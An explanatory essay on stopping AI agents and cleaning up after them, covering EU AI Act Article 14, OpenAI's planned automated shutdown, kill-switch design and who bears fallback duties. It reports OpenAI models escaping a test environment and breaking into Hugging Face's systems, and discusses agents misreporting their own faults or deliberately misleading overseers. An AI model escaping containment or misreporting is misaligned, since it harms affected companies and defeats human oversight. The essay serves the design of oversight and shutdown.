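### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

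Paragraph 4(e) of the EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state.

The system's provider, usually its developer, has to design it so that people can stop it. The people who use the stop button work for the deployer. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

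Paragraph 4(d) of the same article requires that these people be able to reverse the system's output. If an agent has wrongly rejected 60 job applicants, someone could withdraw the rejections. But the article requires only that they be able to do this. It doesn't specify who must find the 60 applicants, or by when.

The requirement covers relatively few agents. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that pays invoices probably wouldn't.

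It also doesn't apply yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14.

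It did change who supervises some of these systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise an AI system when the same corporate group developed the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. National authorities will still supervise outside companies that deploy the system. After a failed stop, the AI Office might therefore examine the stop button's design while a national authority examines how the staff used it.

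### OpenAI's plan for automated shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was the agents' developer and deployer, and it owned the environment they ran in. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before one of OpenAI's own security alerts led OpenAI to investigate. The owner of an affected system may notice a problem first, but it can't stop the agent at its source and may not know whose agent it is.

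OpenAI told two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters (*OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026).

For now, OpenAI's staff decide whether to pause an activity. When the company's monitoring issues one of its most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent acting every two seconds could take 900 actions in that time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a similar rule for training runs, under which the alert may come up to 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. The two delays together would allow 1,800 actions. These are upper limits, but they help explain why OpenAI's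 eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

An automatic stop will sometimes halt a healthy agent, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much disorder the stop causes. Suppose the invoice agent has 80 invoices left to pay when an alert suggests that it is sending money to a thief. At two seconds per action, the agent would finish them in just over five minutes, long before the 30-minute deadline.

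If the alert is true, waiting costs 80,000 euros. If it is false, stopping leaves five paid invoices unmarked, and a 20% chance of paying them again makes the expected loss 1,000 euros. Where *t* is the chance that the alert is true, an automatic stop is worthwhile when

*t × 80,000 > (1 − t) × 1,000*

This holds when *t* is above about 1.2%. If a fallback program can make the missing marks, a false stop might cost only 50 euros of staff time, which would lower the threshold to about 0.06%, or one alert in 1,600. A company that can recover from a stop cheaply can therefore let its monitoring system stop agents on much weaker evidence.

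OpenAI did not send the lawmakers its logs of the break-in, and *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) called the response insufficient for that reason. A company whose systems an agent has changed needs the relevant records to repair them, regardless of what Congress is entitled to see.

Governments may also order a developer to stop. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order the shutdown of models that endanger human life or the economy. Reuters reported in September that the bill was pending in the House of Representatives.

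If a developer were ordered to switch off a widely used model immediately, thousands of agents could stop partway through different tasks. The developer could carry out the order, but it couldn't reconcile thousands of customers' ledgers, so each deployer would need its own fallback program, which shouldn't depend on the same model. Where the danger allows, the order could also give agents a few minutes to reach a safe point. The FAA made a similar exception for aircraft already in the air when it grounded the 737 MAX.

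### Can a failed agent be trusted with its own fallback?

If an agent fails because its judgement is faulty, it would use the same faulty judgement to choose and carry out the fallback. For example, an agent that has mistaken a thief for a supplier might try to make things safe by marking the payments to the thief as correct.

However, the argument doesn't cover every failure. The bank may be offline, or the month's budget may have run out, while the agent is working properly. The agent is then probably a good choice to finish the five marks. SAE draws much the same distinction between its two triggers for cars.

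It is hard to tell whether the agent or the bank is at fault, because a faulty agent may report that the bank is to blame. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports about itself.

Trains and drones can have a separate system that stops them when their controller can't be trusted, such as automatic train protection or flight termination. The equivalent for an AI agent is a program that can withdraw the agent's permissions and runs somewhere the agent can't reach. Singapore's government recommends this arrangement for kill switches. The company also has to test the kill switch, because it can fail, as one did at Goodwood.

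But a separate system may lack information about what the agent has left half-finished. Train protection needs only a few facts, such as the train's speed and how far the line ahead is clear. To stop the invoice agent at a good moment, a system would have to recognize a transfer without a mark as incomplete. A system that lacks such information can make matters worse, as the automatic power cut in Daegu did.

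A company can mostly avoid this problem by using one program to stop the agent and another to clean up afterward. The program that stops the agent only has to cut off its access. The cleanup program needs a task description written before the run and a log the agent can't alter. In the invoice case, those and the bank's records are enough for it to find the five missing marks.

Logs may not be enough for a more open-ended task. A log can show that an agent sent a supplier the wrong delivery date, but not that it planned to send a correction an hour later. That plan may exist only in the agent's memory.

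After losing its permissions, the agent can still help by telling staff what it had left to do, which they can check against the log and other companies' records. Its answer may be wrong, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision. But because the agent can no longer act, people have a chance to catch the mistake.

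This is least useful if the agent deliberately misleads people. The companion report limits its principles to agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised, and excludes agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. With such an agent, people would have to rely almost entirely on the separate stop and the outside records.

### Who could do which part?

A party can take on part of the fallback duty only if it has the information and access that part requires and can act in time. The table applies this test to each of the five parts.

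| Part | User | Deployer | Environment owner | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | If something alerts them in time | Yes, with independent monitoring | Unusual activity on its systems | Faults that affect many customers | Outside problems, but not reliably its own faults |
| Deciding | Which result they want | Yes, mostly in advance | How to protect its own systems | Whether to suspend a faulty model | Only if its judgement is sound |
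| Doing it | Can press stop | Can withdraw permissions | Can cut off the server or network | Can switch off a model it hosts | Can finish steps that someone has named |
| Reaching the end state | For simple personal tasks | Yes, with help from banks and others | For changes on its own systems | Can supply tools for it | Can help under supervision |
| Looking after it | For simple personal tasks | Yes | Can preserve logs and maintain holds | Can correct the fault | No |

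For an agent working for a business, only the deployer can do a substantial share of all five parts, so it should have the duty unless a contract assigns it to someone else. The deployer can pay others to do some of the work. A shop with five employees can't watch an agent all night, but it could buy the agent from a company that does.

Suppose the invoice agent starts behaving strangely at 2 a.m. The deployer's monitoring program withdraws the agent's access to the bank, following thresholds the deployer set in advance. The fallback program then corrects the ledger. The cloud company preserves the agent's memory, and the developer gets a report of the fault. In the morning, an employee accepts the list of unpaid invoices, well before the first one is due. If a payment were due at 3 a.m., the deployer would need someone on call.

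The developer should still be responsible if the stop function doesn't work, and the cloud company should still be responsible if it loses a log it had agreed to keep. The deployer needs the stop function and the log to fulfil its duty, so it should test both before the agent handles real money.

Outsiders such as Hugging Face have no contract with the deployer and shouldn't have to look after somebody else's agent, but they need a way to report it. Bengio and colleagues want agents to have a traceable identity, which could include an emergency contact. Whenever the agent is running, that contact should reach someone with the authority to stop it.
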